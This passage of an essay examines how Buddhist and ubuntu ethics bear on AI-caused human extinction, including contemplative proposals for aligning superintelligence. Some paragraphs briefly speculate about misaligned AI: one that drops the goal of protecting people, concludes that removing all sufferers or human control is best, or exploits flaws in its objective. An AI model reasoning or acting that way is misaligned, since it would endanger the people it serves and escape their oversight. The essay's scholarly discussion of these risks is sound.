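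These passages are less helpful to someone who rejects belief in rebirth, because they may also have to reject the traditional account of what follows an awakened death. Baker also makes the common-sense point that it is hard to believe the best experience of your life was bad on balance. A strong pessimist could reply that unawakened people judge their own experience poorly, but it would be reckless to risk all life on that reply.

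Even strong pessimists could have a reason to fear extinction from AI. If AI killed only humans, animals would go on suffering with nobody left to help them, and a superintelligence might create vast numbers of new minds that suffer.

Baker prefers a "tentatively optimistic" reading, on which duhkha makes a life worse without cancelling the good in it, and conscious freedom from duhkha is positively good. Even so, Baker thinks Buddhists would find it alien to create new beings so that they too could overcome suffering. Buddhists start from a problem that existing beings have, much as a doctor wants to cure patients rather than have more of them. Baker admits that scholars have written very little on the subject. The position also has an internal tension, because if a world of awakened people is better than an empty one, that seems to be some reason to prevent the empty one, even if nobody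 has a duty to have children.

| Reading | What extinction does to its victims | Whether it matters that later people never live |
|---|---|---|
| Rebirth | They are reborn elsewhere and still face duhkha | Future people are existing beings reborn, so the question hardly arises |
| No rebirth, strong pessimism | Their duhkha ends and they lose nothing good | It is better that they never live |
| No rebirth, tentative optimism | They lose their lives and their chance of awakening | Probably not, though an awakened world would be better than an empty one |

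### Reasons to prevent extinction

None of this requires totalism, and Buddhists have other reasons to oppose extinction. One is the rule against killing, which appears in the five precepts for lay people and in every version of the monastic code. Baker also cites the scholar Rupert Gethin, who argues that in Theravada's analytical texts, the Abhidhamma, killing a sentient being can never be entirely an act of compassion. That counts against ending the world out of kindness, though Baker allows a possible exception for bodhisattvas in special cases.

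The precept against killing covers accidents less well. Buddhist commentators traditionally count an act as killing only if the person intended a death, so engineers who destroyed humanity through carelessness might not have broken the precept. Riedener's Thomism is stricter here because it counts careless killing as a kind of homicide.

Compassion for those who would die fills much of this gap. In one of the Jātaka tales, the future Buddha feeds himself to a starving tigress who is about to eat her cubs. The argument from samsaric futility implies that she gains little, since she will eventually end up in hell anyway. Buddhists still admire the deed, and Baker explains that such help leaves the recipient better off and trains the helper in compassion. If saving a tigress from hunger is admirable, saving eight billion people from AI should be too. Baker does not draw that conclusion, but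 it follows fairly directly.

With extinction, Buddhists would also lose the teaching and the chance to practise it. They traditionally hold that humans, unlike other animals, can attain awakening in their present life. Baker suggests that Buddhists who want to build a good society might therefore aim to reduce existential risk, to preserve conditions unusually favourable to awakening. The same reason would apply if everyone survived but could no longer practise. A superintelligence that kept people permanently entertained, and so permanently craving, could be as bad in this respect as one that killed them.

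### Aeons without a final end

Buddhists thought about the distant future long before longtermists did. They measure time in kalpas, cosmic cycles that can last billions of years, and expect another Buddha, Maitreya, to appear long after the present teaching has vanished. From the seventh century, Chinese monks carved scriptures on stone slabs and sealed them in mountain caves so that the texts would survive a dark age. In the thirteenth century, Koreans carved the Buddhist canon on more than 80,000 wooden blocks. The Korean court also had a more immediate aim, as it hoped to win the Buddha's protection against the Mongols.

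Belief in rebirth also changes the argument about future generations. Jecker and colleagues say that people who never exist are not wronged. But for a traditional Buddhist, the people of the year 3000 are already here in other bodies, so looking after the earth helps beings who exist now. This gives a reason to care about the distant future without wanting more people in it.

An existential catastrophe has to be permanent, and little is permanent in the cyclical universe of Buddhist cosmology. After human extinction, other worlds would still contain beings, and a later Buddha would rediscover the teaching. The closest Buddhist equivalent is an immensely long period in which beings suffer and nobody can teach them how to escape, which would be terrible but temporary.

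Buddhists and longtermists also disagree about what success looks like. Many effective altruists hope that humanity will spread through the universe and flourish for as long as physics allows. Baker imagines a spacefaring Buddhist society that travels only out of compassion for aliens. If its members learned that no aliens were within reach, they would attain awakening and leave samsara as quickly as possible. Longtermists would define this peaceful disappearance as human extinction, but a traditional Buddhist would consider it a triumph.

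### How Buddhist writers see the danger

Some Buddhists object to the way longtermists reason about AI. Baker expects the classical tradition to be suspicious of long, speculative chains of argument, including the argument that AI is among the most likely causes of human extinction this century. The further an altruist's actions are from their intended effects, the more room there is for self-deception. *Hope, Now and in the Future* (2022), an editorial from the Buddhist news site Buddhistdoor, similarly holds that karma shapes the future and that only beings with profound insight can see into future lives, so the rest of us should not presume to predict what humanity will be like in the distant future. It also criticises "doomerism", the belief that trying to improve the world is pointless, and recommends a "wise hope" that leaves room to act under uncertainty.

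We may be unable to foresee the year 3000, but that doesn't mean we cannot judge whether a machine under construction is dangerous. The warning about self-deception applies at least as much to people who build such machines and feel sure that nothing will go wrong. The editorial also takes much of its case against longtermism from the Western philosopher Émile Torres, so it is only partly an independent Buddhist view.

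*AI Apocalypse and the Buddha*, a 2025 forum post, goes much further and recommends responding to possible extinction by letting go of hope and control. It claims this would lead to calmer and more skilful action, and that AI could be a fascinating stage in the evolution of consciousness "even if it kills us all". It may well be wise to accept your own death, but accepting everyone else's is harder to reconcile with compassion.

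Other Buddhists take the danger seriously. The philosopher Peter Hershock calls the existential risks of artificial superintelligence undeniable in *Existential Risk or Evolutionary Opportunity*, a talk on AI and human freedom. In *A Buddhist Perspective on AI*, an essay for the Future of Life Institute, he is more concerned with digital platforms that capture people's attention. He argues that people who cannot direct their attention cannot freely form intentions, so the line between choice and compulsion disappears. A Buddhist could regard a permanent loss of this freedom as a catastrophe, since practice depends on it. Soryu Forall, who leads a Buddhist group in Vermont, seems to fear something similar. The Greek magazine LiFO reports in *A sect in America wants to save humanity from AI* (2026) that he went viral by warning that AI threatens human consciousness.

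Many Buddhist teachers focus on the character of AI's makers. Tricycle, an American Buddhist magazine, attributes the AI race to profit, the pursuit of power and "our own inherently competitive mindsets". The newsletter article *Why Buddhism and AI?* reports that the meditation teacher Jack Kornfield told Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that "we are the nation of nuclear giants and ethical infants". Kornfield was adapting a line about nuclear weapons from the American general Omar Bradley. This diagnosis is relevant to catastrophe because a greedy company is more likely to skip safety tests, but a virtuous engineer would still need to know how to control a superintelligence.

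### Building care into a machine

Zeng Yi has pictured a future AI as a Buddha, and other writers have tried to describe how one might work. The Thai philosopher Soraj Hongladarom argued in a 2020 book that guidelines for AI should combine technical and ethical excellence. His standard is "machine enlightenment", which involves realising that all things are interdependent and committing to relieve the suffering of all beings. In an interview with the podcast The Good Robot, he also names compassion and interdependence as the essential principles. His article *How Buddhist Principles Can Help Shape a More Ethical AI* (2024) starts from the 167 sets of AI ethics guidelines listed in an inventory by April 2020. Hongladarom asks what would make such guidelines good, which is a different question from whether AI could end humanity.

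In *Contemplative Wisdom for Superalignment*, Laukkonen, Inglis and colleagues (2025) expect outside controls to fail against a superintelligence, as a chess novice fails against a grandmaster. They want to build good conduct into the way an AI represents the world, and they propose four principles for doing so. Mindfulness would let the system monitor itself and catch harmful subgoals as they form. Emptiness would make it treat every goal as provisional. Non-duality would stop it from seeing itself as separate from others and opposed to them. Boundless care would make it treat the suffering of others as an error to correct. They compare a misaligned AI to a climber so obsessed with the summit of Everest that he steps over an injured man.

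Laukkonen and colleagues tested the idea by giving OpenAI's GPT-4o 100 prompts from a benchmark of harmful requests, with and without instructions to reflect on these principles. Another language model scored the answers on seven criteria, and most versions of the instructions improved safety significantly. They describe the experiment as only a pilot, and like the early experiments on altruism in artificial agents, it leaves open how a superintelligence would behave.

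Thomas Doctor and colleagues proposed in 2022 that care drives intelligence. They argued that an AI that tries to relieve a wider range of suffering must understand more of the world, so its compassion and intelligence grow together. This proposal faces the same objection as Zeng's early hope that a superintelligence would be kind, which is that an AI could understand others without caring about them.

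In *What AI Can't Know* (2026), the psychologist M. J. Crockett argues that nobody can program compassion, because people develop ethical wisdom through their bodies and relationships. Laukkonen and colleagues reply that an AI might benefit from a functional equivalent of compassion even if it felt nothing. A reliable equivalent would be enough for the purpose of avoiding extinction.

Buddhistdoor's *The Dharmic Conundrum of AI* discusses the former monk James Hughes, who argues that a sentient AI would need craving and the illusion of a self. Giving an AI real feelings could therefore create a new problem by adding another being to samsara. By contrast, *AI as a Buddhist Self-Overcoming Technique in Another Medium* (Krašovec, 2025) suggests that AI may be better suited to awakening than humans because it has no organic body to produce desire and attachment. If he is right, some Buddhists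 might not mind machines succeeding us, since they do not believe in a sacred human essence, but they would still have to object if the machines killed us to take our place.

A Korean article, *A Critical Study on the Science-Fictional Premises of Buddhist-AI Discourse* (2026), criticizes Buddhist scholars for borrowing the idea of superintelligence from Nick Bostrom and the futurist Ray Kurzweil without examining the objections to it. Laukkonen and colleagues borrow from Bostrom, whom they cite repeatedly when they describe the danger, and turn to Buddhism for the remedy. Their work is therefore poor evidence that Buddhists would have reached this concern on their own.

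The four principles could also work against human survival. An AI that holds every goal provisionally might hold the goal of protecting people provisionally too. Laukkonen and colleagues rely on boundless care to keep such an AI safe, but they define this as care for all beings without preference, and humans kill tens of billions of farm animals a year. An AI that gave every animal's suffering full weight might not conclude that humans should remain in charge. If its overriding aim were to reduce suffering, it could reach the strong pessimist's conclusion that the surest way is to eliminate everyone who suffers. Laukkonen and colleagues also speak of the flourishing of all beings, which requires that some beings exist, but a designer would need to be very sure that the AI had adopted that aim as well.

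## Does ubuntu ethics set extinction risk aside or widen it?

In ubuntu ethics, people become selves through other people, whereas Buddhists teach that nobody has a lasting self. A common southern African saying is *umuntu ngumuntu ngabantu*, "a person is a person through other persons", where "person" means more than a living human. In *Moral Duties Towards Future Generations*, Nyamudo (2026) writes that people achieve personhood by treating others with kindness and respect and doing their part in the community. Someone who behaves badly enough can fail to achieve it, much as a neglectful parent does in Confucian ethics. But Nyamudo holds that every human has dignity, whatever their wealth or race, so nobody may treat those who fall short of personhood as disposable.

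### Mhlambi's case against the rational individual

Sabelo Mhlambi, who founded an AI company for African languages, applied this account of personhood to machines in *From Rationality to Relationality* (2020). Western thinkers traditionally treated rationality as the essence of a person, and Mhlambi links that idea to the racism and sexism that denied many people full status as persons. AI developers adopted the same idea when they set out to build rational machines, and they train those machines on data from the societies it shaped. Mhlambi is therefore not surprised that AI reproduces old exclusions. Because people think of machines as rational, they are also slower to notice when a program has merely copied a discriminatory pattern.

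The next step is to replace rationality with relationality. Wright (2020), in a research summary also titled *From Rationality to Relationality*, explains that Mhlambi sees personhood as something people maintain by serving their community. The standard has three connected parts: social progress, social harmony and human dignity. People can lose personhood by harming the community and later regain it. The same test could apply to a machine, so Zeng Yi set a demanding standard when he pictured a future AI as a bearer of ubuntu.

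Mhlambi concludes that automated decision systems wrong people by damaging their relationships. Predictive policing software, for example, reduces a person to data points and treats them as separate from their community, which weakens both the person and the community. Companies that extract data from marginalised communities repeat a colonial pattern, justifying what they take in the name of computing as colonisers did in the name of progress.

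A utilitarian could also condemn biased software, so ubuntu ethics adds most when the software is accurate. Suppose a program correctly predicted which teenagers would commit crimes. By Mhlambi's principles, the police could still wrong those teenagers by using the predictions to monitor them rather than to bring them back into community life.

Mhlambi wants AI governed according to its effects on the whole community, including marginalised people and the natural environment. He also sketches an internet built on ubuntu principles. In the Berkman Klein Center's *Q&A*, he says that a process seeking fairness and consensus "is always going to be slow", and that this is fine.

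Neither Mhlambi's abstract nor Wright's summary mentions human extinction. The harms they describe are already happening and would continue even if superintelligence never arrived. But Mhlambi's principles also apply to existential risk, since an AI that killed everyone would fail all three parts of his standard. An AI could also end personhood while leaving everyone alive. Naidoo (2026), in *Ubuntu, generative AI and machine-mediated relationships in South Africa*, asks what happens to relational personhood when many everyday interactions go through machines that "simulate but do not share in human social life". If machines permanently replaced most human relationships, people might be healthy and entertained yet unable to become persons in the full sense. We can infer that an ubuntu thinker should count this as an existential catastrophe, though today's chatbots are a long way from causing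 it.

### Why a machine should not maximise utility

In a chapter of Okyere-Manu's *African Values, Ethics, and Technology* (2021), Thaddeus Metz, a philosopher at the University of Pretoria, gives four reasons, drawn from African ethics, why developers should not program AI to follow utilitarianism and maximise total well-being.

The first reason is human dignity. Suppose a self-driving car can get two badly injured passengers to the hospital in time only by running over a pedestrian. Killing one person to save two might maximise utility, but it would violate the pedestrian's right to life. The second reason is that groups have rights too. If powerful countries enslaved a small African people to extract minerals, the gains to millions of others might exceed the suffering. If so, a weapon designed to maximise utility would fight for the enslavers.

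Metz's third reason is "family first". A household robot that can save either your mother or a visitor should save your mother, even if the visitor is younger and healthier. The last reason is self-sacrifice. A hungry mother may give her food to her son even if she would benefit from it more, which a strict utilitarian would forbid.

Metz calls these values African because they are prominent south of the Sahara. He doesn't claim that all Africans or only Africans hold them. He is not a relativist, since he thinks majorities can be wrong about morality, and he thinks any long-standing tradition probably has something to teach outsiders. Readers anywhere can therefore judge his examples for themselves, which makes his argument more useful than merely objecting that utilitarianism is Western.

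The four reasons are objections to a rule for choosing actions, not to preventing extinction, and they may make the danger from AI look worse. A machine that maximised total well-being might replace humans with digital minds that were happier and needed fewer resources. Metz does not discuss this case, but a right not to be killed for the greater good would clearly forbid it. The same right limits what people may do to reduce the risk. Another of Metz's examples is a sheriff who could stop a riot by framing an innocent man. If the sheriff may not do this, a government may not frame an innocent engineer to stop a dangerous project.

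### The end of every relationship

Metz also has a positive principle, to respect beings for their capacity to take part in harmonious relationships. In the passages that Nyamudo quotes, such a relationship combines sharing a way of life with others and caring for their quality of life. This harmony, modelled on a friendship or a healthy family, is warmer than the Confucian *he*.

It is fairly easy to infer what the principle implies about extinction. An AI that killed everyone would destroy every human with this capacity and end every marriage, friendship and village at once, and it is hard to think of a greater violation of the principle. However, a duty to respect beings who can relate to others is not a duty to create as many of them as possible. The principle therefore does not support totalism, and someone who followed it would give little weight to Bostrom's 10^16 future lives.

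The principle of putting family first complicates the question. By Metz's reasoning, a woman in Lusaka with a sick child should spend her savings on medicine rather than on AI safety. If the risk from AI is tiny, or she can do nothing about it, her duty to her child settles the question. If the risk is large, much of the conflict disappears, because an AI that kills everyone will kill her child too. Duties to people who are close to her and in need now can therefore outrank a remote chance of extinction, but a one-in-ten chance would still matter.

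### Ancestors and the unborn

An ubuntu community includes the dead and the unborn as well as the living. The Ghanaian philosopher Kwasi Wiredu, whom Nyamudo quotes, wrote that no duty to the ancestors is more pressing than leaving the land in good shape for posterity. He thought a traditional African would be "nonplussed" by Western debates about whether the unborn have rights. The philosopher Kevin Behrens, whom Nyamudo also discusses, argues that gratitude to past generations would be hollow unless we treated future ones equally kindly. This closely resembles the Confucian argument from gratitude.

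Nyamudo argues that future people have dignity because they belong to the community and already influence what it does. For example, expectant parents set aside food and clothing. A critic might reply that the unborn cannot earn personhood because they cannot do anything for anyone. Nyamudo answers that they are potential partners in relationships and that expecting them encourages the living to act well.

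This answer works better for people who will exist than for people who never will. Nyamudo illustrates what we owe posterity with a borrowed story about a man who uses up a desert island's resources, so that nobody who arrives after him can survive. The man wrongs the people who arrive later, but after extinction nobody would arrive. As in the Confucian case, duties to the ancestors partly address this problem, since extinction would leave nobody to inherit the land. Nyamudo does not make this argument about extinction, but it follows from the duty Wiredu describes.

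Nyamudo explicitly puts living people before future people when their needs conflict. Suppose a government has saved gold for future generations, and a storm destroys many citizens' houses. Nyamudo thinks the government should spend the gold on the people who need shelter. They are in danger now, whereas the threat to future people is only probable, and the country can save more gold later. Future people also depend on the living for their existence.

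Most of these reasons favour preventing extinction over helping the storm victims. Nobody can make up for extinction later, and it would kill everyone alive and leave no descendants. Only probability favours the storm victims, because they certainly need help, while an AI catastrophe may never happen. How much that matters depends on the size of the risk.

### Opposite conclusions from the same idea

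Sundeep Waslekar, who heads a think tank in Mumbai, uses ubuntu to argue for concern about catastrophe. In the Jordan Times column *Ubuntu of Artificial Intelligence*, he translates the word as "I am because we are" and reasons that if advanced AI devastates everybody, "I am also finished". He thinks South Africa is well placed to lead on the issue because it gave up its nuclear weapons voluntarily. But he complains that almost 300 expert groups sent South Africa suggestions as host of the G20, and their recommendations on AI covered only inclusion and access to technology.

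Waslekar's argument depends less on ubuntu than he suggests, since a complete egoist also has reason to fear an AI that kills everyone. A more distinctively ubuntu claim would be that even a lone survivor would have lost nearly everything, because a person is a person through other people, and there would be none left.

Augustin Kassa, a theologian at Villanova University, reaches a very different conclusion in *Ancient Wisdom, African Philosophy, and Future Technology* (2025). He calls moratoria driven by existential fears misguided and possibly harmful. He points out that humans have always depended on technology and might have died out without sharp stones for hunting and defence. Drawing on ubuntu and ancient Egyptian cosmology, he describes God, humanity, the cosmos and technology as parts of one connected whole. He thinks people fear AI because they see it as a separate object that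 someone can exploit, and he would rather change that outlook than restrict the technology.

Kassa nonetheless allows that Geoffrey Hinton's warnings may be legitimate, and agrees that technological systems can develop a momentum that overrides their makers' intentions, which is a large part of what Hinton fears. Being connected to something does not make it safe. Kassa's Egyptian material could also support a pause. He praises *ma'at*, the principle of order that guided Egyptian technology and kept creation from descending into self-destruction. People who lived by such a principle might well decline to build a machine they couldn't control. Mhlambi also starts from human interconnection, and he is content for AI development to go slowly.

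### How African safety researchers define the danger

African researchers who work on AI safety write less about cosmology. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams et al., 2025) defines the field broadly, to include security, ethical, socioeconomic, environmental, technical and existential risks from the most advanced models. It distinguishes immediate risks from remote ones that could be catastrophic. Its African examples include altered audio clips that worsened ethnic tensions during Kenya's 2022 elections. The paper reports that only 26.8% of the states measured showed any concrete activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability, and that no African country hosted a dedicated AI safety institute.

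Segun and colleagues propose a five-point plan:

- policy that puts the human rights of the most vulnerable people first
- an African AI safety institute
- public education about AI
- an early-warning system with tests in more than 25 African languages
- an annual African Union forum on AI safety and security

In *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations*, Ireri, Abungu and colleagues (2026) focus on severe risks, which they define as risks that advanced AI will kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause losses equal to 5% of a country's GDP. They chose a percentage because AI companies' thresholds of hundreds of billions of dollars miss disasters in small economies. A loss of $200 billion would be about 6% of Britain's annual output but about 150% of Kenya's. For São Tomé and Príncipe, the 5% threshold is only about $40 million.

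Ireri and colleagues say that a $200 billion loss would be an "existential crisis" for Kenya, meaning that the country might lose its currency and need decades of international support. That would be a national disaster rather than an existential risk to humanity. Their threshold for deaths is also roughly a million times lower than the death toll of human extinction.

They use ordinary risk analysis, which looks for a hazard (a source of danger), a vulnerability (a weakness that lets it do harm) and exposure (where the two meet). The hazard may be the same everywhere while vulnerability and exposure vary. From 1955, the World Health Organization led a malaria eradication campaign that used much the same strategy around the world. It succeeded in many regions but failed in Africa, partly because public health systems there were weak. An AI medical adviser tested in a well-equipped hospital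 could similarly fail in sub-Saharan Africa, where only 40% of health facilities have reliable electricity. The harm counts as severe only if it is also sudden and would not have happened without advanced AI.

Ireri and colleagues also considered whether Africa has its own forms of misalignment. They concluded that it does not, because developers everywhere train models with the same mathematics and similar designs. A model that learns to exploit a flaw in its objective will do so "whether deployed in Lagos or London". African languages and conditions may expose failures that other tests missed, but those failures are universal, which counts against the view that misalignment is a Western preoccupation.

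Ireri and colleagues do not appeal to ubuntu, and Segun and colleagues take their categories of risk from the International AI Safety Report 2025, not from African philosophy. Their work shows that people can study catastrophic risk from an African standpoint without relying on ubuntu or longtermism. It also leaves out some of what an ubuntu ethicist would fear, such as a slow decline in human relationships. That decline would not meet the definition of a severe risk, because it would be gradual and might not kill anyone.

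African governments seem less interested in catastrophe than these researchers. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026) examined 35 speeches and statements, and national AI strategies from 13 countries. Every strategy strongly emphasised development. Few documents paid much attention to the concentration of power or the risks of increasingly capable systems, although Morocco went further than the rest. The paper quotes Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, as saying "Our slumber worries me more than AI". Iluobe and Selvan attribute the pattern to scarce resources, optimism about growth and the influence of technology companies, none of which is specific to ubuntu.

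### Does ubuntu change the analysis?

If African researchers can study these dangers without ubuntu, it may add nothing to the analysis. The University of Cape Town's *Beyond a buzzword* (2025) finds that writers on AI ethics often invoke ubuntu without letting it change their analysis. Privacy and consent are exceptions. The usual liberal rules let each person decide how others may use her data, even though that data also affects other people. For instance, a woman who uploads her DNA reveals a good deal about her brothers.

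Ubuntu also widens the idea of existential risk. People can see that killing everyone is wrong without it, so it matters more in the case where everyone survives but people permanently stop forming relationships with one another. A utilitarian might accept that future if people enjoyed it, but an ubuntu thinker would still have a reason to reject it.

Kinfe Yilma (2025), of the University of Leeds, questions the common assumptions that ubuntu is an ethic for all of Africa and that it is clear enough to guide AI ethics. The disagreement between Kassa and Waslekar gives some support to the doubt about clarity. But Christians and utilitarians also disagree among themselves about whether to pause AI, and few people conclude from this that Christianity or utilitarianism has no content.

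Bernard Matolino and Wenceslaus Kwindingwi made a more radical criticism in *The End of Ubuntu* (2013), arguing that ubuntu suited small, close-knit communities of the past and that political elites have promoted it in modern South Africa for their own ends. Metz replied in 2014 that neither point refutes ubuntu as a moral theory, because politicians can misuse a sound idea, and people in a modern city can still share a way of life and care about one another. Waslekar concedes there may be some truth in the charge that South Africans do not follow ubuntu in everyday life, but people can fail to live up to a correct ethic.

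The number of people involved may make ubuntu ethics harder to apply to extinction than to city life. Ubuntu duties are strongest towards people one has lived with, but extinction threatens eight billion people, nearly all of them strangers to one another. Metz can answer that everyone capable of harmonious relationships has dignity, including strangers. He cites the Ghanaian philosopher Kwame Gyekye, who thought such impartial concern explained why African villagers traditionally welcomed visitors they had never met.
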